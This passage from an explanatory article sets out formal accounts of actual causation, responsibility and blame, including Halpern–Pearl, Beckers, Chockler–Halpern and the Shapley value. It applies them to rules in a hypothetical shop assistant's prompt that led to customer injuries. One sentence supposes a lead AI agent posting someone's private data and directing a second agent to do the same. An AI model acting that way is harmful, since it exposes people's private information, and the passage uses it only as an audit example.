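Halpern calls each member of a joint cause part of a cause, and says that this is often what people ordinarily mean by "cause", so the disagreement between the versions is partly about terminology. But only the 2015 version distinguishes rules that are each a cause by themselves, as in the 12 conversations that needed all three rules, from rules that are a cause only together, as T and W are in the single incident. There, the 2015 version in effect lists the smallest changes that would have protected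 the customer, which are deleting D or deleting both T and W. The NESS sets, {D, T} and {D, W}, are the combinations that were enough to hurt the customer. An auditor planning a repair would probably find the 2015 list more useful.

Safety engineers draw fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) adapts all three versions to fault trees.

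### Singling out the rule that fired

In the refund case the decisive fact is that the agent never approved the refund under the backup rule. The 2015 version allows the investigator to hold that fact fixed, so BF stays at 0. Now switch off the quick rule:

QF = 0, BF = 0, so R = max(0, 0) = 0.

The thief gets nothing, so the quick rule is a cause. The backup rule is not, because with B = 0 the agent still pays under the quick rule, and holding other variables at their actual values can't prevent that. The backup rule isn't part of a joint cause either, because the quick rule already qualifies alone and AC3 excludes anything superfluous.

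The 2005 version gives the same answers by a different route. If the shop switches off the backup rule, payment depends entirely on the quick rule. Switching off the quick rule doesn't similarly show that the backup rule was a cause, because AC2 then requires the harm to still occur when BF is set back to its actual value of 0, and in that case the thief gets no money.

Philosophers usually illustrate this structure with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The important fact is that Billy's rock never hits the bottle.

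Holding BF at 0 with the quick rule off means assuming that the agent doesn't approve the request, even though the backup rule is on and the request has been open for over a minute. In the real system, that would happen only if something broke. The assumption is useful because it blocks the backup route and leaves only the route that the agent actually took.

The same technique can also give a silly answer. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the drinker dies. All three versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, even though there would have been no poison without it.

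### Same equations, different intuitions

In a simpler version of the story, the assassin decides not to add the poison. The bodyguard puts in the antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Survival required either no poison or an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the one for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. People call the lightning a cause of the fire, but most would deny that the antidote caused the survival. A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the two cases alike. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

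The proposed addition ranks situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what happened. Poisoned coffee without an antidote doesn't meet that standard, so the antidote is not a cause of survival. The ranking also handles the case of the assassin who wanted to flatter the bodyguard, because poison without an antidote would contradict that assassin's plan.

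Normality can reflect how often things happen, what morality requires or what people have agreed to do. Halpern acknowledges that this may give the modeller too much freedom, since a suitable ranking can make almost any claim of causation false. The garden shop could exploit this freedom by insisting that joking replies without warnings were its normal practice and that sober replies with warnings were abnormal. Neither T nor W would then count as a cause of the single incident.

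Halpern's answer is that the ranking need not be arbitrary. Psychologists have studied what people treat as normal, and the law often supplies a standard. If a seat belt fails to meet the legal requirement for strength, a court can treat it as a cause of a death. If it meets the requirement and breaks under extreme force, the court will blame the circumstances of the crash. For AI rules, an auditor could use a published safety policy or an industry standard in the same way, provided that it existed before the incident. (Normality matters even more when the complaint is that a guardrail failed to act.)

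### What the log leaves out

The results also depend on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose the log of the single incident has an extra field, M, which is 1 if the customer received the figure in a sober reply without a warning. This happens when D and W are in force and T is not:

M = min(D, W, 1 − T)

harm = max(min(D, T), M).

These equations describe the same assistant and customer as the original one, and they predict the same harm whatever rules are in force. In the incident, M was 0 because the reply was a joke. If we hold M at 0 and switch off T, the harm disappears, so T is now a cause by itself. W is no longer a cause or part of one. If the log for the same assistant and customer instead has separate fields for a joking reply with a warning, a sober reply without one and a joking reply without one, then T and W are each causes by themselves.

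Halpern gives a forest-fire example with this structure and regards the sensitivity as an advantage. Adding a variable for how the fire started suggests that we care how it started. He thinks people who disagree about causes are often really disagreeing about the model, and that it helps to make that disagreement explicit. This defence is reasonable, but the definition gives a lot of influence to whoever designed the logs, which in an AI incident will often be the company under investigation. An auditor should at least check whether adding or removing a field changes the conclusion.

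Whether one factor counts as a cause can also depend on what values another factor could have taken. In a case that Halpern takes from Wright, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The 15 units are a but-for cause. Under the 2005 version, the 13 units are also a cause if the first defendant could have released, say, 4 units, because then the 13 would have made the difference. They are not a cause if the first defendant could only have released all 15 units or none. A numerical limit in an AI system can fit either case, depending on whether engineers can adjust it or only turn it on and off.

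### Beckers's alternative

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, says that examples alone can't settle which definition is correct, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions. Beckers instead starts from the idea behind NESS and works out twelve formal versions of it. One is equivalent to the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, but its 2001 and 2005 predecessors don't match any of the twelve.

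Beckers prefers a version with two conditions. First, the suspected cause, together with some facts that actually held, must have been sufficient for the harm along some route, whatever happened to variables off that route. Second, some alternative to the suspected cause must not have been sufficient along that route or any part of it. In the single incident, D and T together guarantee the harm whatever W is, but D without T does not, so T is a cause by itself, as are W and D. In the refund case, only the quick rule is a cause.

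The advantage of Beckers's definition over the 2015 version is clearest in a case from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient follower to join in a murder, and both shoot the victim. Either shot alone would have been fatal. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so the leader's action is a but-for cause. The follower's shot made no difference given the leader's, and under the 2015 version it is neither a cause nor part of one. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Under Beckers's definition, both are causes. The same problem would arise if a lead AI agent posted someone's private data and told a second agent to post it too. An audit using the 2015 version would omit the second agent.

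Beckers also shows that the 2005 and 2015 versions can change their answers for reasons that seem irrelevant. Suppose a harm occurs if rules X and Y are both in force, or if rule Z is:

harm = max(min(X, Y), Z).

Rules X, Y and Z are all in force. If someone switched on Y separately, X counts as a cause, at least jointly with Z, but if the software switches on Y automatically whenever Z is on, X doesn't count. Under Beckers's definition, X is a cause in both situations.

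The debate continues. Since 2020, the philosophers Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions of causation, which they divide into three competing types. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that their latest definition belongs to all three types, and points out that they have changed their minds about what separates pre-emption from some superficially similar cases. Even Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) makes some progress by using a modified but-for test to justify its definition, though only for simple sequences of actions that bring about an effect. For now, auditors should name the definition they used and report whether another would have changed the answer.

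### How much computation it takes

An investigator can apply any of these definitions by hand when there are three rules, but larger models are difficult. Even the easiest versions of the problem are NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is quick to check, but every known exact method of finding one can become impractically slow as the model grows.

| Version | Single cause, two-valued variables | General case |
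|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The 2005 version is harder because the investigator must find a contingency and then show that the harm persists under every partial version of it. This nested search puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ. For joint causes, the investigator must also prove that no smaller set would do, so Aleksandrowicz and colleagues had to define a new class, D₂ᴾ, for the general case. Halpern showed that the 2015 version requires only one search for a cause and one proof that nothing smaller works, without the nesting.

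These are worst cases, and a practical audit can limit the search. A prompt with 40 rules has over a trillion subsets, any of which might be a joint cause. But it has only 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, so an auditor who accepts the risk of missing a larger combination can check just those.

Industry has used approximations for years. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a tool in RuleBase, IBM's software for checking hardware designs. When a design violates its specification, RuleBase produces a trace of the signals leading to the failure, and the tool marks the causes on it with red dots. Computing the exact set of causes would keep engineers waiting too long, so the tool goes through the trace once and marks an approximate set. Chockler says the approximate set matches the exact one on all but contrived examples. The tool also uses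 only the specification and the trace, which are much smaller than the whole design.

### What an auditor needs to know

To tell pre-emption from overdetermination, an auditor needs evidence of what happened between the input and the output. Halpern requires the model to include a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. In a shooting, that might be which side the bullet entered or the time of death. For the refund, it is a log entry showing when the agent approved the payment and under which rule. If the log records only that both rules were in force and that the thief got the money, the best available equation is R = max(Q, B), which treats the two rules identically.

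*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the definition of actual cause from structural equations to other formal descriptions of counterfactuals. This helps when a situation is awkward to write as equations, but the auditor still has to know what would have happened otherwise.

The shop can learn this for one conversation with the support assistant by replaying that conversation under all eight configurations. The result is an equation only if each configuration always leads to the same outcome. Halpern keeps chance out of the equations by putting everything unpredictable into a background variable that the investigator takes as given. For a language model, that variable would have to include the random choices made in generating the reply, which a transcript doesn't contain.

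When software applies rules in sequence, engineers can record which one fired and when. They can't do this for the lines of a prompt, because a language model reads the whole prompt before replying and no separate event corresponds to a line firing. If two lines both tell the assistant to leave out warnings, an auditor can't tell from the reply whether it followed one or both. Unless there is other evidence, the auditor should treat such lines as overdetermining the harm, and look for pre-emption among filters, tools and agents that act one after another.

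## Scoring how responsible each cause is

Tests of actual causation give yes-or-no answers, and the NESS test doesn't distinguish D from T and W in the single incident. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a score that does. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so it scores 1. Anything that isn't an actual cause scores 0.

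Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any of those six voters could have reversed the result by switching, so each scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before one voter could reverse the result, so each voter scores 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6.

In the single incident, D scores 1. The harm depends on T only if someone first switches off W, which is one change, so T scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. W scores 1/2 for the same reason. (These imagined changes are the kind that the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition allow.)

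The refund case shows that the score has some of the same difficulties as that definition. The quick rule scores 1 if the investigator is allowed to hold fixed the fact that the agent never approved the refund under the backup rule. But Chockler and Halpern point out that an investigator may want to exclude that assumption as unreasonable. If so, the investigator has to switch off the backup rule first, and the quick rule scores 1/2. The backup rule scores 0 in either case.

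### Scores that don't add up to 1

The scores add up to 2 in the single incident and to 3 in each of the 12 conversations that needed all three rules, so they are not shares of a fixed total. This is an advantage if we want to know how close each rule came to deciding the outcome. If the scores had to add up to 1, three rules that were all necessary would get 1/3 each, and so would three rules that were each sufficient alone. But deleting any one rule would have protected the customer in the first case, whereas all three would have had to be deleted in the second. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each rule 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

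*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) applies the score to a London siege in which three police marksmen shot an armed barrister. Each wound alone could have killed him, so each shot scores 1/3. The barrister's decision to aim his gun at the police scores 1. An inquest found that the marksmen had fired lawfully, so the scores describe causation, not guilt. The paper also notes that murderers don't get shorter sentences just because more people took part in the killing.

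Unnormalised scores are less useful for dividing damages. If two children's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, each throw scores 1/2, but Chockler and Halpern don't conclude that each child owes $50. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from one child if the other has no money.

The score also depends on what counts as one change. If someone pastes W into the prompt twice, both copies would have to be removed before T mattered, so T's score in the single incident drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the assistant behaves the same way. Lagnado and colleagues make a similar point about numerical variables, where one large change might count as one step or as several.

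Chockler and Halpern acknowledge other limits of their score. A lone voter who wins an election 1–0 scores 1, as does each of the 100 winners in a 100–99 vote, although the 100 may feel that they share the responsibility. In another example, two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold only 999 pounds. Chockler and Halpern give each person a score of 1/2, and suggest weighting the variables so that the larger load scores more. By their own definition, though, each person should score 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch, and the weights affect a score only when something else must also change. If each load were enough to break the porch alone, the weights would work and the scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

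### What the rule's author knew

We calculate the degree of responsibility on the assumption that we know all the facts. To judge a person, Chockler and Halpern use the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew before acting. We list the situations the person considered possible, multiply the degree of responsibility in each by the probability the person gave that situation, and add up the results.

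Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. They know that exactly one of them has a live bullet, but they don't know which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought their own bullet had a 1 in 10 chance of being live, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who had the live bullet but was certain it was a blank would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

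The same distinction applies to someone who writes a harmless rule that a later rule makes dangerous. Suppose an employee of the garden shop wrote T when the prompt contained neither W nor D, and nobody planned to let the assistant give exact figures. In every situation the employee considered possible, D was off and nobody came to harm, so the employee's degree of blame is 0, even though T scores 1/2 in the single incident.

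A lawyer might reply that the employee should have known better, and Chockler and Halpern's definition can use the knowledge that someone should have had. Suppose the employee had ignored a memo which said that D would arrive next month and that W had a 50% chance of joining it. For the customer in the single incident, T would score 1/2 with W in force and 1 without it, so the degree of blame is

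(1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 3/4.

That calculation assumes that this customer will turn up. Over all 1,000 conversations, T's scores add up to 6 with only T and D in force and to 15 with all three rules, so an employee who knew only the memo and what customers are generally like would have a degree of blame of about 0.01. The figure is low because nearly all customers come to no harm under either prompt.

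Knowledge gained after the event can change the score a lot. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the statistician Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone gets ill, the spraying costs the neighbour an expected $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a 1 in 3 chance that they would not have caught it without the spraying. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

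The shop could use the same reasoning for a complaint from an injured customer whose transcript is missing. If all three rules were in force, the customer is one of the 30. In 12 of those conversations T's responsibility is 1, and in another 6 it is 1/2. These add up to 15, so T's expected responsibility is 15/30 = 1/2. W's is 23/30 and D's is 28/30. With the alternative list of customers, which has the same harm rates, T's expected responsibility would be only 12/30.

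### Alternatives, costs and intentions

Degree of blame takes no account of how much a safer choice would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this cost. They start with how much an act raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if act) − P(outcome if alternative)).

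They then reduce δ if the alternative would have been more expensive:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N.

N is a number larger than any cost, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. We repeat the calculation for every alternative and take the highest result. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, δ is 1, but the cost factor can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

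Suppose the shop's manager leaves all three rules in force but could have deleted at most one line. Deleting either T or W would lose the shop 10 units of business, deleting D would lose it 50, and N is 100.

| Alternative | δ per conversation | Cost factor | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete T | 0.012 | 0.9 | 0.0108 |
| Delete W | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |
| Delete D | 0.028 | 0.5 | 0.0140 |

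The manager's blameworthiness is 0.018, and the main failing was leaving W in place. If N were 1,000, the blameworthiness would be about 0.027 and the main failing would be leaving D in place. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

The probabilities need not be the person's own. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, but nobody would excuse the driver because of that estimate.

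Intention is a separate matter. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act been unable to affect it. Whoever wrote W presumably wanted shorter replies and would have written it even if it had no effect on injuries. If so, the injuries were unintended, though the author may still be to blame for them.

Blameworthiness works badly for groups. If every fisherman in a fleet has good reason to think the others will overfish, nobody can save the fish stock alone, so everybody's blameworthiness is low. The same would be true of two teams that had each pasted W into the shop's prompt. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the group as if it were one person, which would make the fleet's blameworthiness close to 1. They leave open how to divide that among the members, and later work has used the Shapley value to do so.

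Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt blameworthiness to systems in which an AI model makes the decisions it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. They judge a mistake by what the AI ought to have known. If the AI makes a mistake without referring the case, they hold both the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. This encourages caution, but it can assign responsibility for an omission that made no difference. It also assumes that an AI can bear responsibility, which Porter and colleagues reject when responsibility means being held accountable.

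### Responsibility before and after a run

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, separate responsibility judged in advance, over everything that could happen, from responsibility judged after one particular run. They describe the situation as a game in which players make choices and chance decides the rest. They then define responsibility for groups of players, always taking the smallest groups that qualify:

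- A group has *forward responsibility* if its members could guarantee from the start that the harm never happens, whatever everyone else does.
- After a harmful run, a group has *strategic backward responsibility* if at some point in that run its members could have guaranteed a safe outcome, given what they knew.
- It has *causal backward responsibility* if different choices by its members would have prevented the harm, with everyone else's strategy and the luck of that run held fixed. The members may have had no idea of this.

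Baier and colleagues then use the Shapley value to give each player a number, averaging over the groups. Only all ten marksmen together could guarantee the prisoner's survival, so each has 1/10 of the forward responsibility and of the strategic backward responsibility. The marksman who had the live bullet has all of the causal backward responsibility.

In another example, three accident victims each need a helper, and four bystanders arrive one at a time. In advance, each bystander has a responsibility of 1/4. Suppose the first and third help and the others do not. The fourth then has all of the strategic backward responsibility. Two victims already had helpers when the fourth arrived, so the fourth, unlike the second, knew that one more helper would save the last victim.

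Now suppose a different person controls each of the shop's rules. Forward responsibility, which a manager needs when assigning safety duties, concerns how to guarantee in advance that no customer is ever harmed. W's and D's owners must both switch off their rules to guarantee this. Switching off T is neither sufficient nor necessary, so T's owner has no forward responsibility. An investigator of one injury needs causal backward responsibility, which concerns who could have prevented it. In the single incident, either D's owner alone or T's and W's owners together could have prevented the harm, so T's owner has some causal backward responsibility.

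Baier and colleagues prove a connection between forward responsibility and strategic backward responsibility for games in which players remember what they have seen and done. A group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a group with strategic backward responsibility for every possible harmful run, and no smaller group meets this condition.

Baier and colleagues object to Chockler and Halpern's score because it depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets there are. In one of their games, player 3 could prevent the harm together with either player 1 or player 2. A score based only on the size of the smallest group would give all three players 1/2, although player 3 has two possible partners and the others have only one. Baier and colleagues instead give player 3 a forward responsibility of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

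### How people share out blame

Psychologists have found that people's judgements differ from the formula in much the same way. In three experiments reported in *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked people to assign blame to the members of a losing team. In the second experiment, 61 psychology students at University College London rated four players. The team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed at a clicking game. A always failed, and the researchers varied which other players failed.

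| Players who succeeded | A's score by the formula | Average blame for A (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 6.95 |

The students blamed A most when A's success would have won the game, and less when B had succeeded, since the team then no longer needed A. The order of the averages fits the formula but not the simpler idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed, because A would then get the same blame whether B or C was the one who succeeded. The first experiment, with 83 students in Jerusalem and a story about four chefs, produced the same pattern for the situations it included.

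The formula mispredicted people's judgments in two ways. In both experiments, C's success alone did not significantly change the blame for A, although the formula raises A's score from 1/3 to 1/2. And when everybody failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B, although the formula gives all four a score of 1/3. Zultan and colleagues noticed that C could become decisive in two ways, if D and A succeeded or if D and B succeeded, while A could become decisive only if both C and D succeeded.

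They changed the formula to count every such path and tested it on 40 people online. To succeed, this team needed D to succeed, along with either C or both A and B. When everybody failed, the original formula gave C and D a responsibility score of 1/2 each, while the new one gave D 0.6. Participants rated D's responsibility at 19.25 out of 20, C's at 15.35 and A's at 13.00.

Counting paths doesn't explain everything either. In the 2013 experiment by Lagnado and colleagues, also with 40 participants, people held each of four failed players more responsible when the team had needed all four to succeed than when it had needed only one. The formula gives the opposite ranking, with 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, because one player's success would have changed the result only in the second. Participants seem to have considered how important each player was before the game as well as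 whether that player could have changed the result. The formula's correlation with their ratings was 0.77, and adding a measure of prior importance raised it to 0.90. Some improvement was expected, because the researchers fitted the balance between the two measures to the same ratings.

When the structure of the game stayed the same, the original formula predicted responsibility ratings well. Average ratings were 48 when making the player decisive required two other changes, 58 when it required one, and 82 and 90 in two cases where it required none.

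People's judgements of responsibility also depend on factors unrelated to counterfactuals. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, tested 170 situations and found that people held a voter more responsible the closer that voter was to deciding the result, but also when the vote was unexpected, such as a vote against the voter's own party. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) explain such judgements as a combination of a person's causal role and what the act reveals about their character. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that swapping who gave an instruction and who carried it out changed people's ratings of causation and blame, but did not significantly change their views about what would have happened otherwise.

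These experiments are a good reason to explain the score whenever an audit report uses it, even though none of them asked people to rate prompt lines, which have no character. Many readers would probably take "responsibility 1/2" to mean half the blame.

### Use in checking programs

Engineers also use the score in formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a design satisfies a written specification. When a design passes, they want to know which parts of it the specification tested. The standard coverage check changes one element at a time to see whether the design fails, so it has the same weakness as leave-one-out. In an example from Chockler, the specification requires that every request eventually get a grant, and the system answers one request with three grants. Removing any one grant still leaves the specification satisfied, so the check counts none of them as covered.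 Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each grant a score of 1/3.

That score also measures fault tolerance, because the system would still satisfy the specification after losing any two grants. However, many low scores can be a sign that the design contains needless repetition or that the specification is incomplete, perhaps because it should have required the event to happen three times.

Computing exact scores is impractical except in very small systems, so Chockler recommends setting a threshold and looking only for the most influential causes. The same shortcut would work for a prompt. For example, finding every rule that scores at least 1/3 means testing the removal of up to three rules at a time.

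### Counting changes and ignoring odds

The formula counts how many changes would make a cause decisive, but not how likely those changes are. To see the problem, take a customer who will get hurt if the reply contains an exact figure and either has a joking tone or lacks a warning. T and D are always in force. Consider two versions of the shop's prompt:

- In version A, W is in force in all but 1 of every 1,000 conversations.
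- In version B, two experimental rules replace W. Each is enough to remove the warnings, and the software switches each on independently for a random tenth of conversations. This customer happened to get both.

Suppose W was on for the customer in version A. T then scores 1/2 in version A, because one rule would have to be off before T mattered, and 1/3 in version B, because two would. But both experimental rules are off in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of version B conversations, and T then decides whether such a customer gets hurt. T decides this in 0.1% of version A conversations.

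Measures that use probability reverse the order. In version B, T's expected responsibility for such a customer is (0.81 × 1) + (0.18 × 1/2) + (0.01 × 1/3), or about 0.90.

| Measure for T | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility in this incident | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Expected responsibility before the rules are assigned | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Increase in the probability of harm from keeping T | 0.001 | 0.81 |

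The auditor might bring probability into the first row by using Chockler and Halpern's weights and giving unlikely changes a heavier weight, but would have to choose how to convert probabilities into weights. Reporting the increase in probability alongside the score is simpler. For someone deciding whether to keep T, the increase is the better guide, because it shows that deleting T would do almost nothing for such customers in version A but protect most of them in version B.

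## Dividing the harm into shares with the Shapley value

Sometimes people need to divide a harm completely. Two companies that injured someone together have to split the compensation, and a firm may want to charge each department for its part of a loss. Leave-one-out effects and degrees of responsibility don't work for this because they don't add up to the total. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who act together share the result. Here the players are the rules and the result is the harm.

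### Adding the rules in every order

Suppose the garden shop starts with no rules in force, then adds its rules one at a time and records how much each one changes the harm rate. The changes always add up to 30, but their sizes depend on the order in which the shop adds the rules.

| Order of adding | T adds | W adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, W, D | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| T, D, W | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| W, T, D | 0 | 2 | 28 |
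| W, D, T | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| D, T, W | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| D, W, T | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values.

Measuring each rule's contribution in only one order can be badly misleading. If the shop had added D after T and W, the harm rate would have jumped from 2 to 30, and D would seem to have caused 28 of the 30 harmful conversations. If D had come first, it would have added only 4. A company's change log records only one order, so an investigator who relies on it will tend to blame whoever edited the prompt last.

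For larger numbers of rules, it is easier to group the orders by which rules come before rule i:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of rules, the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and s is the number of rules in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the rules in S come before i. With three rules, it is 1/3 when S has no rules or two, and 1/6 when S has one. For T, the sum is

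(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/3 × 12) = 5.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill together, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Similarly, a three-word line in a prompt can have as large a share of the harm as a long paragraph.

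### Why this average

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to v(all) − v(none).
- *Symmetry*: two rules get equal shares if they would add the same harm to every set of other rules.
- *Null player*: a rule that never changes the harm gets 0.
- *Linearity*: if the harm is the sum of two kinds of harm, a rule's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each kind.

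Other methods are possible if we drop one of these conditions. Splitting the harm equally among all the rules violates only the null player condition, and leave-one-out effects violate only efficiency.

Linearity is the hardest condition to justify in general. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that adding two games together often has no clear meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook's description of the condition as "mathematically convenient". Linearity seems much more reasonable for counts of harm. In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (2022), Napel and Welter want the division of damages to be the same whether a court handles them separately or together. Likewise, an auditor who studies pool injuries and garden injuries separately should get the same totals as one who studies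 them together.

Linearity also lets the shop calculate the shares one conversation at a time. In the single incident, the harm requires D and either T or W. Of the six possible orders, D completes a harmful combination in the four where it isn't first, T only in DTW, and W only in DWT. The shares are therefore D 2/3, T 1/6 and W 1/6. Chockler and Halpern's scores were D 1, T 1/2 and W 1/2, so T's score was half of D's, while its Shapley share is only a quarter of D's.

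If the harm in a conversation needed two rules, each gets 1/2, and if it needed all three, each gets 1/3. Adding these shares across all 30 conversations gives 5, 10 and 15 again. The alternative list of customers has the same harm rates, so it gives the same totals. The shop can therefore calculate its overall shares without knowing what would have stopped any particular customer.

The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf index, which averages a rule's effect over every set of other rules and gives each set the same weight. This is the average effect the rule would have if a coin toss decided whether each other rule was in force. The index doesn't divide the harm into shares, because the rules' indices need not add up to the total. For T, the four effects are 0, 0, 6 and 12, so its index is 18/4 = 4.5. W gets 9.5 and D gets 14.5, which makes a total of 28.5, not 30. In the single incident,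 the indices are D 3/4, T 1/4 and W 1/4, which add up to more than the one injury that happened.

### Dividing damages in court

Courts sometimes reach very similar divisions without the formula. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses the case of Mrs Webb, a Barclays Bank employee whose leg had been weak since she had polio as a child. In 1994 she fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at an NHS hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and asked the hospital trust to contribute.

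The Court of Appeal of England and Wales valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. The trust had nothing to do with the fall, but the amputation would not have happened without negligence by both the bank and the trust, because the claimant would not have been seeing the trust's doctors if she had not fallen. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the bank would pay for the fall and half of the amputation, or £109,949, and the trust would pay £56,004. The court thought the trust was much more to blame for the amputation and made it pay 75% of that part, so the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

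Ferey and Dehez point out that this is a weighted Shapley value, which gives up symmetry so that a court can take fault into account. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, recommends a similar procedure. The court first separates the damage into parts according to who caused them, then divides each part among the parties who caused it, according to their responsibility. AI auditors could do the same by running experiments to find which rules were necessary for each part of the harm. They would then have to judge how careless the people behind those rules had been.

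Ferey and Dehez also propose a test of whether a division is fair. No group of wrongdoers should pay less than the harm they would have caused without the others, or more than the harm their involvement added. The shop's shares pass because T's 5 lies between 0 and 12, W's 10 between 2 and 20, and D's 15 between 4 and 28, and each pair's combined share is also within its limits. When successive wrongdoers each make an injury worse, the divisions that pass are exactly the weighted Shapley values.

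The test fails when harm is overdetermined. In the single incident, only D is a but-for cause, so D has to be assigned all the harm. If either of two rules alone would have caused a whole loss, no division can pass, because each rule would have to be assigned the full amount. The ordinary Shapley value still gives an answer in such cases, and Ferey and Dehez use it in another paper, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), to measure each wrongdoer's causal contribution.

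### Blame within a group

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could measure how blameworthy a fishing fleet was as a whole, but not divide that blame among its members. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first work out how far each possible subgroup could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and reduce that figure if coordinating would have been burdensome. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is almost impossible, so there is very little blame to divide.

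In their main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a good bill, and five members vote no. One of the five thought each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise those chances by pressuring each other. Switching her vote would have cost her 2,000 units. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If switching would have cost her only 500 units, her blame rises to 0.120, but the group's stays the same. A member with the first set of beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022 of blame, presumably because she could have done more to persuade the others.

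The philosopher Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members. The flavour of a good stew comes from how the ingredients combine, so it makes no sense to credit the carrots with a percentage of it. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would probably reject the efficiency condition. The same objection applies to the 12 conversations that needed all three of the shop's rules. Giving each rule four of them is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that four of those injuries belonged to T. The alternative is to credit all 12 to the combination, as its dividend.

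A more practical problem is that the Shapley value can blame an agent more for switching to behaviour that improves the team's result, even when everyone else behaves as before. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) raise this problem in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They study agents that act in sequence and share a goal, and measure how much worse the agents did than a perfect team. They suggest that a sensible method should not increase an agent's blame for such an improvement.

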